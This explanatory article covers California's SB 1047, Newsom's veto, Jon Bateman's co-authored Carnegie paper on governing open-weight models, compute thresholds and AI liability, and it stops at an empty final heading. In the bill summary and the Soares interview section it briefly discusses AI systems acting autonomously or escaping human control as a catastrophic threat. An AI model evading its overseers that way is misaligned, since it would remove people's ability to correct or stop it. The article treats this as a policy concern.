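# Jon Bateman, California's SB 1047 and the tradeoffs in AI regulation

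## SB 1047, its veto and what Bateman is on record as saying

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February, both houses of the legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have required companies training the most expensive models to check whether those models could help someone cause mass casualties and to write down how they planned to prevent it. It would also have let the state's attorney general hold companies accountable if they were careless.

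Jon Bateman co-directs the technology program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. He came there from the Pentagon, where, according to his Carnegie biography, *Jon Bateman*, he was an intelligence analyst, a director for cyber strategy, and a speechwriter and adviser to General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He also hosts Carnegie's podcast *The World Unpacked*. Web searches for his name and the bill turn up no comment by him on SB 1047 or its veto, though they can easily miss a remark on a podcast or a post on social media. Two months before the veto, he published a joint paper on AI governance with seventeen co-authors.

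### What the bill required

The bill's requirements depended on its definition of a "covered model." The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined this as a model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on additional data, created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. In 2024, most covered models were still to come. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, a commentary from Carnegie's California program, place them just beyond flagship systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4.

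California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the computing thresholds by January 2027 and every year after that. The dollar thresholds were set in the statute and would have risen only with inflation. The agency could therefore have kept up with changes in how much computation a dangerous model needs, but covering a model that cost less than $100 million to train would have required new legislation, unless the model was an expensive fine-tune of a covered one.

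The duties concerned "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a crime if a person did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Other harms of comparable severity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

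Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and tampering, build a way to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, and the attorney general could ask for the full one. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and put safeguards in place. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained.

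The bill's standard throughout was reasonable care, the ordinary legal duty to take the precautions a sensible person would take against harming others. It contained no list of tests to pass. A court would have considered the quality of the company's protocol, whether the company had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, reports opposite reactions to this approach. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio praised it as a light touch because it left design and testing decisions to the developers. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, thought it premature to impose requirements while the science of AI safety was still underdeveloped.

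Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, objected to the shutdown duty, arguing that other developers would not build on a model that somebody else might have to switch off. The final wording partly met this objection because it covered only models and copies "controlled by a developer". The duty would not have applied to a copy that someone had downloaded and ran on their own machines, but businesses that used a model through its developer's servers would still have lost it in a shutdown. Other parts of the bill would also have required makers of open-weight models to take reasonable care, before release, over what others might do with the copies. Anyone can download the weights of such models, which are the learned numbers that drive their behaviour.

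From January 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights.

Under the bill, the attorney general could sue over a violation and seek an injunction, damages and legal costs. Except for whistleblower violations, developers could be fined only if a violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Fines could not exceed 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the bottom of the covered range, those limits were about $10 million and $30 million. These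 sums are modest compared with the $500 million of damage that counted as a critical harm, so most of the deterrent would have had to come from damages and from the power to stop a release.

Smaller provisions of the bill would have protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. The bill also included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster intended to widen access to computing power.

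### The amendments and the votes

The bill went through ten amended versions, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a page that tracks its history. The last two, from August 2024, made substantial changes. Earlier versions would have created a Frontier Model Division within the Government Operations Agency, and a California State Assembly committee analysis describes the division as overseeing the whole scheme. The August amendments replaced it with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have had the much smaller job of approving the agency's regulations and guidance. They also concentrated enforcement in the attorney general.

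The amendments also removed criminal penalties for perjury, replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard with reasonable care, and reduced the state's power to act before any harm had happened. Kohler notes that some advocates of regulation thought the result was a watered-down compromise. Anthropic, which had proposed changes and got some of them, moved to measured support, while Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed opposed.

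Published figures for the Assembly vote differ. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), the official record, shows the bill passing by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives 49 to 15, and the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gives 41 to 9. The Journal for that day notes members changing their votes on other bills after the roll call, so the other two figures may be early counts. The Senate had passed the bill by 32 to 1 in May. It accepted the Assembly's amendments by 30 to 9 on 29 August, so opposition there had grown even though the bill had become milder.

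### The veto message

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted mandatory safety protocols with enforceable consequences. He objected to the bill's criteria for what to regulate.

Newsom argued that a model's size is a poor guide to its risk. The bill covered models based on computation and cost, regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. A large model would have faced the strict standards even when doing something trivial. He added that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous as the covered ones or more so, in which case a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

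These two objections have different remedies. A narrower law would address the burden on harmless uses of large models, but covering dangerous small models would take a wider law, which would reach the startups and university groups that the $100 million floor exempted. A law could in principle meet both objections by regulating models according to their measured capabilities, whatever their size, but Newsom did not propose one. His test of high-risk deployment works for a system that screens job applicants or controls a power plant. It does much less about a model that can explain to any user how to make a weapon, because that danger depends on what the model can do and hardly at all on the setting where a company has deployed it.

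Newsom also wanted regulation to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. He did not mention that the bill had a modest mechanism of this kind, which required the agency's yearly revision of the computing thresholds to reflect the scientific literature and the size of models already identified as likely to cause critical harm.

Newsom was more open to state regulation than many of the bill's opponents. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress does nothing, provided it is based on evidence and science. He pointed to more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks that he had signed in the previous thirty days. He also said he would work on the next steps with Li and other researchers, as Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds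 to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations.

### Bateman and the joint paper

The joint paper came out of a meeting unrelated to SB 1047. In late April 2024, Carnegie brought together people from different sides of the debate over open-weight models for several days of talks at the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center in Italy, and those who attended co-signed the result. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) sets out seven points of "emerging consensus" and seventeen open questions about how to govern foundation models, which are AI models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other products are built on.

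The eighteen signatories include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Hugging Face; academics from Harvard, Princeton and Berkeley; and people from civil society organizations such as the Partnership on AI. Four of them, including Bateman, worked at Carnegie.

Carnegie published the paper on 23 July, five weeks before the Assembly vote. Its main text does not name SB 1047. It mentions draft bills once, in passing, as one of the things that already influence companies' decisions about how to release a model, and includes one sentence of general praise for state governments' political agility. Even a signatory who was thinking of the California bill would have been thinking of the July version, which still contained the Frontier Model Division and the "reasonable assurance" standard, so nobody at Bellagio could have been endorsing or rejecting the version that reached Newsom's desk.

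Bateman co-signed the seven consensus points, so it is fair to hold him to them as positions he was willing to publish under his name. But the wording may not be his, and he may not hold every point equally firmly. Bateman and colleagues allow that some of the points may need revision, and they add that none commits them or their organizations to act. The seventeen questions tell us less about his views. His signature shows that he agreed the questions were unsettled, but the options listed under them may not be anyone's preference.

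Bateman's name comes first on the paper, ahead of seventeen others listed alphabetically from Baer to Zvyagina, which suggests that he led the work. A lead author usually has more say than the rest over what goes in, but Bateman needed a text that the other seventeen would accept. They included people from Google, Meta and Anthropic, which soon disagreed over SB 1047. According to Axios, Google and Meta opposed the bill and Anthropic cautiously supported it. The signatories signed for themselves, and their views of the bill may have differed from their employers'. Still, a paper signed by people from companies on both sides is weak evidence of whether any one signatory would have supported the bill.

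Carnegie published two commentaries on SB 1047, neither by Bateman, who runs a different Carnegie program. Scott Kohler, a nonresident scholar at Carnegie California, wrote the first on 11 September 2024, while Newsom was still deciding. Kohler and Ian Klaus, Carnegie California's founding director, wrote the second on 8 October. Both pieces were fairly favorable to the bill, and Kohler and Klaus wanted future legislation to keep its "trust but verify" approach, a mandatory baseline of transparency and diligence with room for companies to experiment above it. Both carry Carnegie's notice that it takes no institutional positions on public policy and that the views are the authors' own, so there is no Carnegie position on SB 1047 to attribute to Bateman.

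Alongside Kohler's commentary, Carnegie lists *Trust but Verify: Implementing Frontier AI Policy in California and Beyond*, a report by Scott Singer, Bateman, Michael Chen and others. Like the Bellagio paper, it has many authors, but its title suggests that it addresses California's AI rules more directly.

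## Weighing the benefits of AI models against their risks

SB 1047 would have required developers to consider, before releasing a model, whether it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Bateman and colleagues want developers to weigh the benefits explicitly too. In deciding whether to release a model, and how openly, a developer would compare the risk the release adds (marginal risk) with the benefit it adds (marginal benefit). A model that only repeats dangerous information already available in libraries and through search engines adds little risk.

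### Choosing a baseline

A developer needs a baseline to measure how much risk a model adds. Bateman and colleagues offer search results as one possible baseline and leave open which others would make sense. The choice can determine whether a model is released. Suppose a novice has a 1 percent chance of carrying out some attack with a search engine alone, and each new model raises that chance by one percentage point. If developers accept an increase of up to two points and measure it against the best model already available, they will approve every release, and the chance will reach 11 percent after ten releases. With the search engine as the baseline, they would reject the third model.

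The signatories discuss a similar problem elsewhere. They describe "boiling frog" scenarios, in which AI's influence grows so gradually that decision-makers fail to respond, and they want evaluators to consider a model together with the other models, technologies and people around it. They admit that analysis on this scale is extremely difficult. SB 1047 used a simpler baseline by exempting information that people could reasonably find from other sources.

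Bateman and colleagues also want more powerful models to face broader and stricter tests before release, and closer monitoring and enforcement afterwards. They describe the tests available in 2024 as mostly nonstandard, impossible to repeat, incomplete and remote from real conditions. The bill's record-keeping rules would have made the tests easier to repeat.

### Slowing some releases

For the vast majority of models released by mid-2024, Bateman and colleagues saw no known harms that outweighed the apparent benefits of broad public access. They make an exception for a small number of existing models and an unknown number of future ones, whose capabilities could exceed what the available safeguards can handle. For these they recommend "precautionary friction", or measures that slow a release. For example, a developer can restrict a model at first and widen access in stages, or give outsiders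 limited access for a particular purpose. Bateman and colleagues think developers should in many cases apply some friction before publishing the weights of frontier models, those at or near the most capable level of their time.

The argument for friction is strongest for open weights because nobody can recall them. A company that finds a flaw in a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it, but the company cannot do either to copies on other people's machines.

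Even so, waiting to release a model delays its benefits. Suppose a model would bring its users $10 million of benefit a month but might have a flaw that would cause $5 billion of damage. Three more months of testing would have a 50 percent chance of exposing the flaw if it exists. If there is a 1 percent chance that it exists, waiting avoids $25 million of expected damage but forgoes $30 million of benefit, so the developer should release now. If the chance is 2 percent, waiting avoids $50 million of expected damage, so the developer should wait. With testing as immature as the signatories say it is, nobody can tell which of these estimates is right.

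Bateman and colleagues accept this and call release decisions value judgments that depend on how much risk and uncertainty the decision-maker will tolerate. They ask that these judgments be well reasoned, consistent, openly explained and based on more than profit. Two companies could meet all these standards and still reach opposite decisions about the same model. The signatories do not settle who should have the authority to overrule a company. SB 1047 would have given that authority to the attorney general and the courts.

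### The evidence on open models

In July 2024, Bateman and colleagues found no compelling evidence that any major AI company had released an open model that it clearly should have held back. They called this judgment tentative at best, because it was still unclear how to assess a model's overall impact. Their finding is therefore only weak evidence that the released models did no harm. They also said that small models, including some designed to do harm, needed closer scrutiny.

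A late 2023 policy brief, summarized in *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, took a similar view of the most feared dangers, calling the evidence on biological weapons and cyberattacks overstated. But it also reported that people had used open models to make vast amounts of non-consensual sexual imagery and child sexual abuse material. It proposed acting against the sites that spread such material, because making developers liable for all later misuse would amount to a ban on open models. The July 2024 finding is compatible with these harms because it covers only major companies and concerns whether a release was clearly a mistake on balance. Someone who gives more weight to the victims could judge that balance differently.

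The finding concerns the models of its time, so it is not evidence that the more capable open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 are safe. Algorithms have also become more efficient since then, by about sixfold a year according to Ho and colleagues' estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). As a given capability takes less computing power, more developers can afford to build a model that has it, and some will publish the weights. A company that keeps its model closed therefore delays the spread of its capabilities only until others match the model and publish the weights of their own.

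### Thresholds and calls for more evidence

A risk threshold is a line that triggers extra precautions when a model crosses it. Bateman and colleagues discuss thresholds among their open questions, not their points of consensus. They write that numerical thresholds are specific and make it easier to hold a company to account, but "can be reductive and misleading" while the science of evaluation is weak. Thresholds expressed in words adapt better to new circumstances and leave more room for interpretation. They suggest exploring tiered systems that use several variables.

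They saw early benefits in the thresholds that AI companies had begun to set for themselves. The thresholds had raised the status of safety testing inside the companies and had given legislators and litigants something to cite. But the documents that set them out were abstract and did not fully specify how a company would enforce its own limits when money was at stake.

SB 1047 already combined numerical thresholds, which determined the models it covered, with a duty of reasonable care, which required judgment to apply. Newsom's objection to using size as a measure of risk applied only to the thresholds.

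The signatories disagreed about how much improved tests would help. Some hoped that tests would eventually show how close a model was to a danger zone. Others expected people to keep disputing where that zone lies, leaving decision-makers with rules of thumb such as the precautionary principle, which holds that society should act against a possible great harm before science has fully established the cause. Bateman and colleagues warn that people with an interest in delay can exploit the limits of the evidence, as has happened with greenhouse gases, tobacco and toxic chemicals. They want a way to make decisions despite lasting gaps in knowledge.

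This warning complicates the veto message's call for regulation based on evidence. Newsom's request and Representative Lofgren's worry that the science was too young may both have been sincere, but a sincere request for evidence can delay a law as long as a cynical one. The request does less damage if the person making it also says what evidence would be enough and sets a deadline for deciding with whatever evidence exists by then.

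### Two invented models

Bateman and his co-authors did not apply their test to SB 1047. The comparison below is not theirs and uses two hypothetical models.

Atlas is a general assistant that took 2 × 10^26 operations and $200 million to train. Testers find that it helps a would-be attacker no more than a search engine does. Helix is a small model for designing proteins, built from scratch with 10^24 operations for $1 million. Testers find that it gives real help in making a virus more dangerous, help that no existing tool provides. Both developers want to publish the weights.

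SB 1047 would have covered Atlas but not Helix. Atlas's developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model, test it and pay for yearly audits. It could then have released Atlas, since the tests found no unreasonable risk. Helix's developer could have published the model's weights without testing it.

The joint paper's approach leads to nearly the opposite result. Atlas adds little risk and much benefit, so its developer can publish the weights, perhaps after a staged release because the model is near the frontier. Access to Helix should involve some friction, such as limiting it to vetted laboratories. But no one has to apply this approach, and it too could miss risks. Bateman and colleagues want testing in proportion to a model's apparent capability, and a $1 million model may not look capable enough for anyone to test it thoroughly.

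Newsom's objection applies to both cases, because the bill burdens a harmless model and doesn't cover a dangerous one. Regulating high-risk settings, as he prefers, would cover Helix if the law treated biological research as high-risk, but it wouldn't cover a user who downloads the weights at home.

The example favors the joint paper's approach by giving the test results in advance. In reality, the developer of Atlas would not know that the model was harmless until someone tested it, and only the bill, of the three approaches, would have required the developer to check. A general model is also more likely to have unexpected abilities, because its developers discover what it can do after training, whereas the developers of a protein model deliberately chose biological data. This is a reason to use size to decide which general models to regulate, and to write separate rules for specialized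 models in dangerous fields.

### Computing thresholds in 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. His essay, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than that in any single training run.

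SB 1047 would therefore not have applied to most of these Claude models. The agency could have lowered the computing threshold, but that alone would not have covered them, because the $100 million floor would have stayed. At prices where 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, 10^25 operations cost $10 million, so lowering the threshold tenfold would have covered no additional models.

The estimate of sixfold yearly gains supports the same conclusion. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the time of the veto would take fewer than 3 × 10^24 two years later. Newsom's doubts about using size to decide which models to regulate have held up well, although for a reason he did not give. He was worried about small, specialized models, whereas the Claude models are general ones that needed less computation than outsiders had assumed.

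Supporters of size thresholds still have a good reply. Regulators can use computing power as a trigger before a model exists, when there is nothing to test, and SB 1047's first duties began before training. The threshold only has to identify developers who should start looking for danger. It can do that if the most capable models still cross it, and Anthropic's statement allows for this, since it said "most", not "all". Vladimir Nesov made this point on the forum LessWrong in reply to backslashN (2026), who feared in *backslashN's Shortform* that the disclosure was very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Nesov thinks Anthropic's strongest models probably did exceed 10^26 operations. He guesses that one of them, Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10^26, and that matching it with the better methods of 2026 would still take about 10^26. If these outsider's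 guesses are right, a threshold at 10^26 catches the first model to reach a new level of capability but misses later ones that need less computing power, so it can warn regulators about new capabilities but does little to stop them from spreading.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the training compute threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOPs, according to co-founder Sam McCandlish, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains models more efficiently. He also said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, had already fallen outside the rules because they relied on 10^26 alone.

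David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would impose costs that small developers could absorb less easily than rich laboratories. He said the threshold was about 100 times below the level of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, since most of the year's Claude models were less than ten times above the proposed threshold. The concern about cost remains, and it grows as computing gets cheaper and more startups cross any fixed threshold. Restricting the duties to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, would spare some of these startups, as would lighter duties for models just above the threshold.

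Replacing computing power with another single number would also cause problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Kaplan replied that loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower, and so better, loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but scored lower on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks (137 against 149). A limit set between the two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

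Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, add measures of what the finished model can do, and place outside evaluators inside the companies. This resembles the tiered approach that Bateman and colleagues suggested in 2024. Applied to a law like SB 1047, it would use computing power to decide who must prepare before training, and measured capability to decide who faces the stricter duties before release.

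### Bateman and Soares on stopping AI research

*Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a September interview, is the episode of Bateman's podcast on AI that comes closest to these questions. In it, Bateman and Nate Soares discuss whether governments should halt the race to build AI that surpasses humans at every mental task. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wants a binding international freeze on that research, with monitoring of the chips that could support it. He would leave chatbots, self-driving cars and narrow medical AI alone.

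Soares's central argument also challenges precautionary friction. Releasing a model in stages works if developers can learn from early mistakes and correct them. Soares grants that they can learn from weak systems, whose attempts to escape control fail. He argues that those lessons may not hold for a system strong enough to succeed, and that humanity gets no second try with one. If he is right, a slower release would not protect anyone, because the danger begins before release.

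Some positions fall between friction and a freeze. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but argues that developers must slow down enough to proceed safely. 机器之心 reports that Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. This delay is a form of friction too, applied much earlier than the release decisions that the Bellagio group discussed.

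Bateman's opinions in the interview mostly concern feasibility. He compares a freeze with nuclear arms control and limits on overfishing, and calls such talks "extraordinarily painful negotiations" in which national interests collide and trust is scarce. He says international arrangements he has helped debate, such as norms against certain cyber operations, very often "get hung up on this challenge of monitoring and enforcement", according to Carnegie's machine-generated transcript. Soares offers the Stuxnet virus, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, as a model for stopping a rogue project without war. Bateman answers that it only delayed matters and that Israel and the United States later used military force.

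He is more tentative about the downsides of restraint. He wonders whether people in China and in countries without a leading AI industry would see a freeze as the leaders' way of stopping others from catching up, with the United States fixed in first place, and he asks what those countries would get in return. He presents this as an objection other people might have, but he thinks it is one of the obstacles a treaty would have to overcome.

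Many of his other challenges are questions he asks as a host, so they shouldn't be taken as his beliefs. He asks why the police and intelligence agencies could not deal with an escaped AI as they deal with a cartel, and what happens if the country that breaks the treaty has nuclear weapons. He also says that if Soares is right, no nation has an interest in letting events unfold, but this does not mean he agrees with Soares. He calls the book remarkable and ends by telling Soares, "I hope you are wrong".

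The obstacles Bateman raises apply mainly to treaties. California did not need China's agreement to pass SB 1047, and its attorney general could have enforced the law in court. Monitoring would still have been hard, because the state would have depended on audits and companies' disclosures about their own models. Sacks raises a domestic version of the worry about the ladder when he complains that safety rules favor the companies already ahead.

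## Liability, and whether states or Washington should act

SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general new grounds to sue AI developers, but private citizens could already sue them. Bateman and colleagues observe that "the shadow of the law" has affected companies' decisions about releasing models. The phrase refers to actual and possible lawsuits over injuries and copyright, draft bills, and the prospect of later regulation. By their account, a bill can change what a company does even if it never passes. They give no example, so the size of the effect is unclear.

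### Insurance, litigation funds and whistleblowers

Bateman and colleagues think companies and governments have opposite weaknesses. Companies understand the technology and react quickly, but competition and self-interest lead them to make short-sighted decisions. Governments have a public mission and long experience of regulating, but they are often "slow, ham-fisted" and open to capture by special interests. The signatories want arrangements in which each side offsets the other's weaknesses, and they list a few options to explore. In one, companies and civil society groups would set up an independent foundation to decide matters such as the standard a model must meet before release. The other options rely more on private incentives and lawsuits.

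The first is to encourage or require developers to buy large amounts of insurance. The insurer would act as a "soft regulator", because it would have money at stake and could charge more for a risky release or refuse to cover it. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil wanted the bill to include such a requirement, with more coverage for more dangerous systems. He argues that a developer has little reason to reduce risks beyond the point where a court judgment would bankrupt it.

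Suppose a company worth $2 billion plans to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $2 million. It will not pay $10 million for a safeguard that removes the danger. If the state makes it buy $20 billion of coverage, the insurer will charge at least $20 million for the risk, and the safeguard will save the company money. The company would still refuse a $30 million safeguard, though society would benefit from it. Weil accepts that insurance has this limit, since no insurer can cover an unlimited loss. The example also assumes that the insurer knows the odds. An insurer in 2024 would have had to guess them, with no record of past catastrophes and with tests as poor as the signatories describe.

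A litigation fund would pay for lawsuits against people who use a model in ways its license forbids. Developers often have little reason to bring these cases themselves, especially if they gave the model away. A fund would put the cost of misuse on the person responsible, provided that person can be identified and found and has assets. It would do little about anonymous criminals or foreign intelligence services.

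Outsiders can't see what happens inside a laboratory, but an employee may know that the company skipped a test or ignored its result. Legal protection for whistleblowers stops the company from punishing that employee for reporting it, and a dedicated channel gives the employee somewhere to go. Even some opponents of SB 1047 supported its whistleblower protections. After the bill was vetoed, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to members of Congress who had asked for the veto. According to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, the group urged them to lead on the parts of the bill they had said they supported, and called on Congress to pass whistleblower protections.

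### The dispute over reasonable care

Kohler and Klaus argue that AI developers already owe the bill's duty of reasonable care under the common law of torts, the court-made law that lets people sue over injuries. In their view, SB 1047 mostly clarified what developers in California had to do to meet that duty.

They concede that the bill would have widened the state's authority, because California could have imposed costs or sought a court order if a company refused to test an advanced model. This is a large concession. In an ordinary tort case, a victim sues after the injury and has to prove that the developer was careless, whereas the attorney general could have sued over a missing test before anyone was harmed. A company that accepted its existing duty to take care could still have good reason to fear this kind of enforcement.

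Representative Lofgren questioned what the duty would mean in practice. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, she wrote that the bill's liability provisions depended on voluntary guidance that did not yet exist from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. Kohler and Klaus report that opponents similarly thought the bill's audits would write immature practices into law. Kohler and Klaus reply that independent audits could help flexible standards develop and clarify existing tort duties. Lofgren's problem remains after the veto. If an AI system causes a disaster, a jury will still have to decide what a careful developer would have done, and it may have no audit or published protocol to help it.

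In their request for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies complained of "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". By then the bill used a reasonable care standard, so a developer's liability depended on whether it had been careless. The complaint would fit strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took every sensible precaution.

In Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, worried that a developer who had done the proper safety tests could still be liable if someone else modified the model and caused harm. He compared this to banning the production of raw materials because somebody might make something dangerous from them. Kohler and Klaus report that the bill's supporters said the amendments had largely resolved the concerns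 about open source.

The amendments resolved part of Surman's concern by giving large-scale fine-tuners their own duties. But Bateman and colleagues note that bad actors can fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards, usually for far less than the bill's $10 million minimum. The original developer would therefore have had to take reasonable care over the cheap modifications that people worry about most. A developer who had tested how easily others could remove the safeguards, and acted on the results, would have had a good defense, because reasonable care doesn't mean guaranteeing the outcome. Surman's comparison with raw materials is less persuasive. Governments already restrict the sale of some raw materials, such as uranium, so the comparison doesn't settle which models are dangerous enough to restrict.

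Weil thinks the law should make developers limit access to a frontier model unless they can be confident that it could not cause enormous damage in the wrong hands. He would accept some harm to open-source development as a result.

His main complaint was that the bill demanded too little. He was writing in May 2024 about a version with the older "reasonable assurance" standard, but his argument applies at least as well to reasonable care. He says nobody knows how to make frontier systems reliably safe, so a developer can follow every recognized practice and still cause a catastrophe. Victims would then have to prove that the developer should have used a better method, possibly one that nobody had thought of. Strict liability removes the need for that proof and gives the developer a reason to look for the better method.

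Weil finds a precedent in the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, which makes companies strictly liable for harm from blasting and crop dusting. The doctrine applies to uncommon activities that carry a highly significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. He grants that courts may hesitate to put any kind of software development in this category.

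One objection to strict liability is that it would discourage innovation. Weil replies that developers would only have to pay for the harm they cause, so a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable to build. This holds only if the developer captures enough of the benefit. Suppose a model would produce $300 million of benefit and $100 million of expected harm, and the developer would keep $40 million of the benefit as profit. Society would gain $200 million from the release, but under strict liability the developer would expect to lose $60 million, so it would not release the model. The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose developers give most of the benefit away.

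If the expected harm is $400 million instead, the release is a mistake and strict liability prevents it, provided the developer can pay. A duty of reasonable care might not prevent it, because victims may be unable to prove the developer should have known the risk was so high. The choice between the rules depends partly on which error is more common, and Bateman and colleagues do not choose a rule. The insurance they mention could work with either.

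### State agility and federal gridlock

Bateman and colleagues describe American AI governance in 2024 as patchy. They write that fragmented authority in Washington had led federal officials to fall back on "ill-fitting powers" such as the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. The Biden administration used it to make AI companies share certain safety test results with the government. They note that Congress, which might have supplied a better legal basis, has increasingly struggled in recent decades to pass major laws.

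They suggest a long-term effort to draft model federal laws, so that Congress has a well-considered starting point if political will appears abruptly, for instance after a court decision or an AI-related catastrophe. Events in 2026 lend this idea some support, even without a disaster. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined a Republican's effort to write a federal AI law after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with striking cyber abilities.

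The signatories say that state governments have independent legal powers and are often more politically agile than the federal government. This supports some role for the states, but it falls well short of supporting SB 1047, and an agile legislature can also pass a bad law quickly. The signatories make the point alongside others about traditional regulators and the services that host models, and they call only for more thought about how these all fit together.

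Elsewhere, Bateman and colleagues sort AI problems by the level of government that suits them. They expect national and local governments to lead on matters that depend on local values and conditions, such as bias, fairness and misinformation. Catastrophic risks, they write, "most clearly call for international governance", though they see only a long and narrow path to it. This could be a reason for California to leave such risks to others, or to act while international agreement remains out of reach. Bateman and colleagues do not say which they would prefer.

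### The House Democrats' letter

On 15 August 2024, eight House Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto the bill. Lofgren led the group, and the other signers were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called the request a rare intervention in state politics by members of Congress.

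In the letter, which Roll Call quotes, the signers repeated Lofgren's point that the science was immature. They also said the bill concentrated on extreme scenarios while largely ignoring demonstrable harms such as misinformation and non-consensual deepfakes. They predicted risks to California's economy "with very little public safety benefit", and thought it unreasonable to expect developers to fully control what users do.

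The complaint that the bill neglects some harms is a weak reason for a veto, since one bill need not cover everything. California's legislature was passing other AI bills at the same time, and Newsom signed 17 of them, according to a lawyer Roll Call quotes. The economic complaint is harder to dismiss, because a state that drives away developers loses both the companies and its influence over them.

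After the veto, Lofgren said in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats that the issue "should be handled at the federal level" and that Congress and the administration were both acting on it. Wiener blamed the lack of binding rules partly on "Congress's continuing paralysis" over technology. Events over the next two years supported Wiener on this point. In September 2026, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* reported that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor.

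### Would fifty sets of rules be a problem?

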